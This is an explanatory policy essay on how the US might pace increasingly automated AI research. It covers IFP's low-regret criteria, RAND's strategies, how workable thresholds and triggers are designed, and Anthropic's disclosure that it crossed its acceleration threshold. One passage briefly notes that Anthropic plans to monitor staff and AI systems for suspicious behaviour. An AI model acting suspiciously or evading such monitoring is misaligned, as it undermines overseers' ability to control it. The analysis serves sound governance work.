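In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the employees' argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress. They found evidence that companies were getting closer to automating their research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

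They therefore looked for low-regret policies, meaning ones that cost little, or still help, if the forecast behind them proves wrong. IFP proposes five criteria for a near-term policy:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger never appears.
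4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

More money for CAISI meets all five criteria, since the government needs good testers whatever happens. A ban on new data centres fails the second and third. IFP fears that politicians will rush into such bans if automated research causes a crisis and nobody has prepared a better policy. A voluntary limit would fail the fourth, because less careful companies would gain an advantage over those that accepted it.

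IFP considers "pacing" too vague and defines it more narrowly. Experts would identify in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from that research. The company could use those resources to make AI safer, strengthen society's defences or bring existing AI to more customers. Overall progress might still be much faster than today.

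Computing power suits this plan because a chip that is serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time. A company that switched chips from training to serving customers would also keep earning money from those chips, which would make the limit easier to accept.

IFP wants CAISI to draft the thresholds, along with rules on human oversight and on dividing resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. It does not think current evidence justifies applying them. On Noahpinion, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, particularly if the government implements it badly.

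Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations would extend the American lead over China. They include stricter controls on chips and the machines that make them, better protection against theft and distillation, and more electricity for data centres. IFP argues that a larger lead would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. For example, if American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies continued as before, a five-month lead would last ten months and an eight-month lead would last sixteen.

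These seven measures mix resilience with competition. A government that wanted to race would adopt most of them, and a company with a larger lead could use it to move further ahead instead of slowing down. China might also see tighter controls as an attempt to dominate it, which would make an agreement harder. To keep an agreement possible, IFP wants Washington to use its existing AI talks with Beijing to develop joint guidelines, and to fund technology that lets each country check what the other is doing in its data centres.

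### Amodei's call and RAND's "Freedom of Action"

IFP lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, among those who have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company in its October prospectus but treats other measures to manage the pace as something the whole industry would have to do together.

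That condition is reasonable, since a rival could overtake a company that stopped alone. It also means Amodei's support changes little until a government or an industry agreement binds the other companies. IFP goes further than a general call by asking who would set the thresholds and where the freed resources would go.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, as Clark explains in *Import AI 473*, would have the United States spend money now so that it can choose later, without committing it to any particular pace. The strategy aims to keep a geopolitical advantage and ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. The government would invest in AI safety and in ways to share AI's benefits, learn to monitor computing power and verify agreements, modernise its security agencies, and write emergency plans for AI crises.

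The right choice later would depend on five uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time, build defences and invest in resilience | The case for faster development gets stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying advanced AI becomes more attractive | Restrain AI, or find other ways to protect civilisation |
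| Can people cooperate to restrain AI? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Only coercion could restrain it |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The United States might sensibly act alone | No country can use AI to dictate terms to the rest |
| Can a state suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some developers can press ahead while others hold back |

RAND compares seven strategies the United States might eventually follow, ranging from American dominance to a verified global halt. The "Preparedness" strategy is closest to the resilience agenda. It includes voluntary commitments, staged deployment, independent evaluation, incident reporting and the capacity to recover from AI incidents.

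Clark compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seatbelts. He co-founded Anthropic and supports pacing, so he is not a neutral reviewer. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support extreme efforts to keep options open.

A government cannot keep every option open by waiting. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a country that puts off building a defence that takes three years will not have it next year. Freedom of Action is therefore more useful as a reason to start preparations that take a long time than as a reason to postpone decisions. A separate strategy from RAND, AGI Rideout, is more specific. Its aims are to deter conflict over AI and make the AI ecosystem more resilient, rather than to win the race or slow it.

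### What a workable trigger needs

A trigger for changing course needs a measurable sign, someone with the authority to declare that it has appeared, and an action that is ready to start.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, 2025) collected experts' views on 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that several stakeholders should set thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They disagreed about what role the computing power used in training should play. Computing power is one of the easiest indicators to measure, but a more efficient training method can make a model more dangerous without using more of it.

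A government needs to practice the action as well as plan it. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from AI. The participants identified playbooks and capabilities they thought a country would need before such a crisis. A government could rehearse for a trigger in the same way. For example, it could give officials a false report that a company had crossed a threshold and time their response.

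A limit imposed by a trigger also needs a way to end. A new research agenda on pacing, which Clark summarises, covers how decision-makers would tell whether a limit has worked or failed, and whether they should lift it all at once or in stages.

### Anthropic's threshold as a test case

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This is a good test of triggers because the company set the threshold in advance and now has a strong commercial reason to continue as before.

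*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later, it declared that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic defines the sign as a year in which AI progresses as much as it would in two years at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues. The company can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects the doubling. In November it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the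 threshold.

Allowing expectations to count makes sense because benchmarks lag behind research. If it takes six months to detect that the pace of progress has doubled, developers will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate before anyone responds. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Even the observed figures were hard to interpret. METR had judged an earlier crossing plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

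Authority is the weakest part, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected the evidence and decided when to declare it met, without needing confirmation from any outside body. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic plans substantial action, but this does not include slowing down. It intends to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of alignment. It has stronger recommendations for the whole industry but says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company is still working out what meeting the threshold implies and has promised further reports.

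A two-stage trigger would address some of these problems. An expected doubling could prompt low-effort steps, such as showing the forecasts to CAISI and preparing to move computing power. More demanding steps could follow once independent evaluators had confirmed the doubling.

### Whether people will ignore or abuse triggers

A company has strong reasons to ignore a trigger that would be expensive to act on. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in computing commitments by early November. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. A trigger that required Anthropic to stop research on self-improvement would threaten the whole business.

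States may be no more willing to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues object to plans for a halt at a danger threshold because armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. A rival might promise to stop and then continue in secret. This objection is stronger against a complete halt than against moving resources to defence, which a country might want to do anyway. Both policies would still need some way to check compliance.

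A government could also use a trigger too readily. A president might declare that a threshold had been crossed to punish a disfavoured company, or a leading company might lobby for thresholds that only its competitors would cross. In the invented example, if a false alarm raised the cost of the third policy under slow progress from 3 to 7, its largest regret would be 5, no better than that of the other two policies, even if the trigger worked perfectly under fast progress.

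AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addresses the same problem when it compares ways to limit companies. Limits based on the risk of each company's AI would be ideal if officials applied them well, because companies would benefit from choosing safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. But judgements of risk are subjective, so this approach is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than the alternatives.

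A simple numerical limit is harder to manipulate but more likely to restrict harmless work or miss a new danger. The law could reduce abuse by requiring officials to publish their evidence, except for details that would help attackers, and by ending any limit after a few months unless Congress renews it. If Congress is slow, some useful limits would lapse too early. That may be acceptable, because a permanent limit prompted by a false alarm could deprive the country of useful technology for decades.
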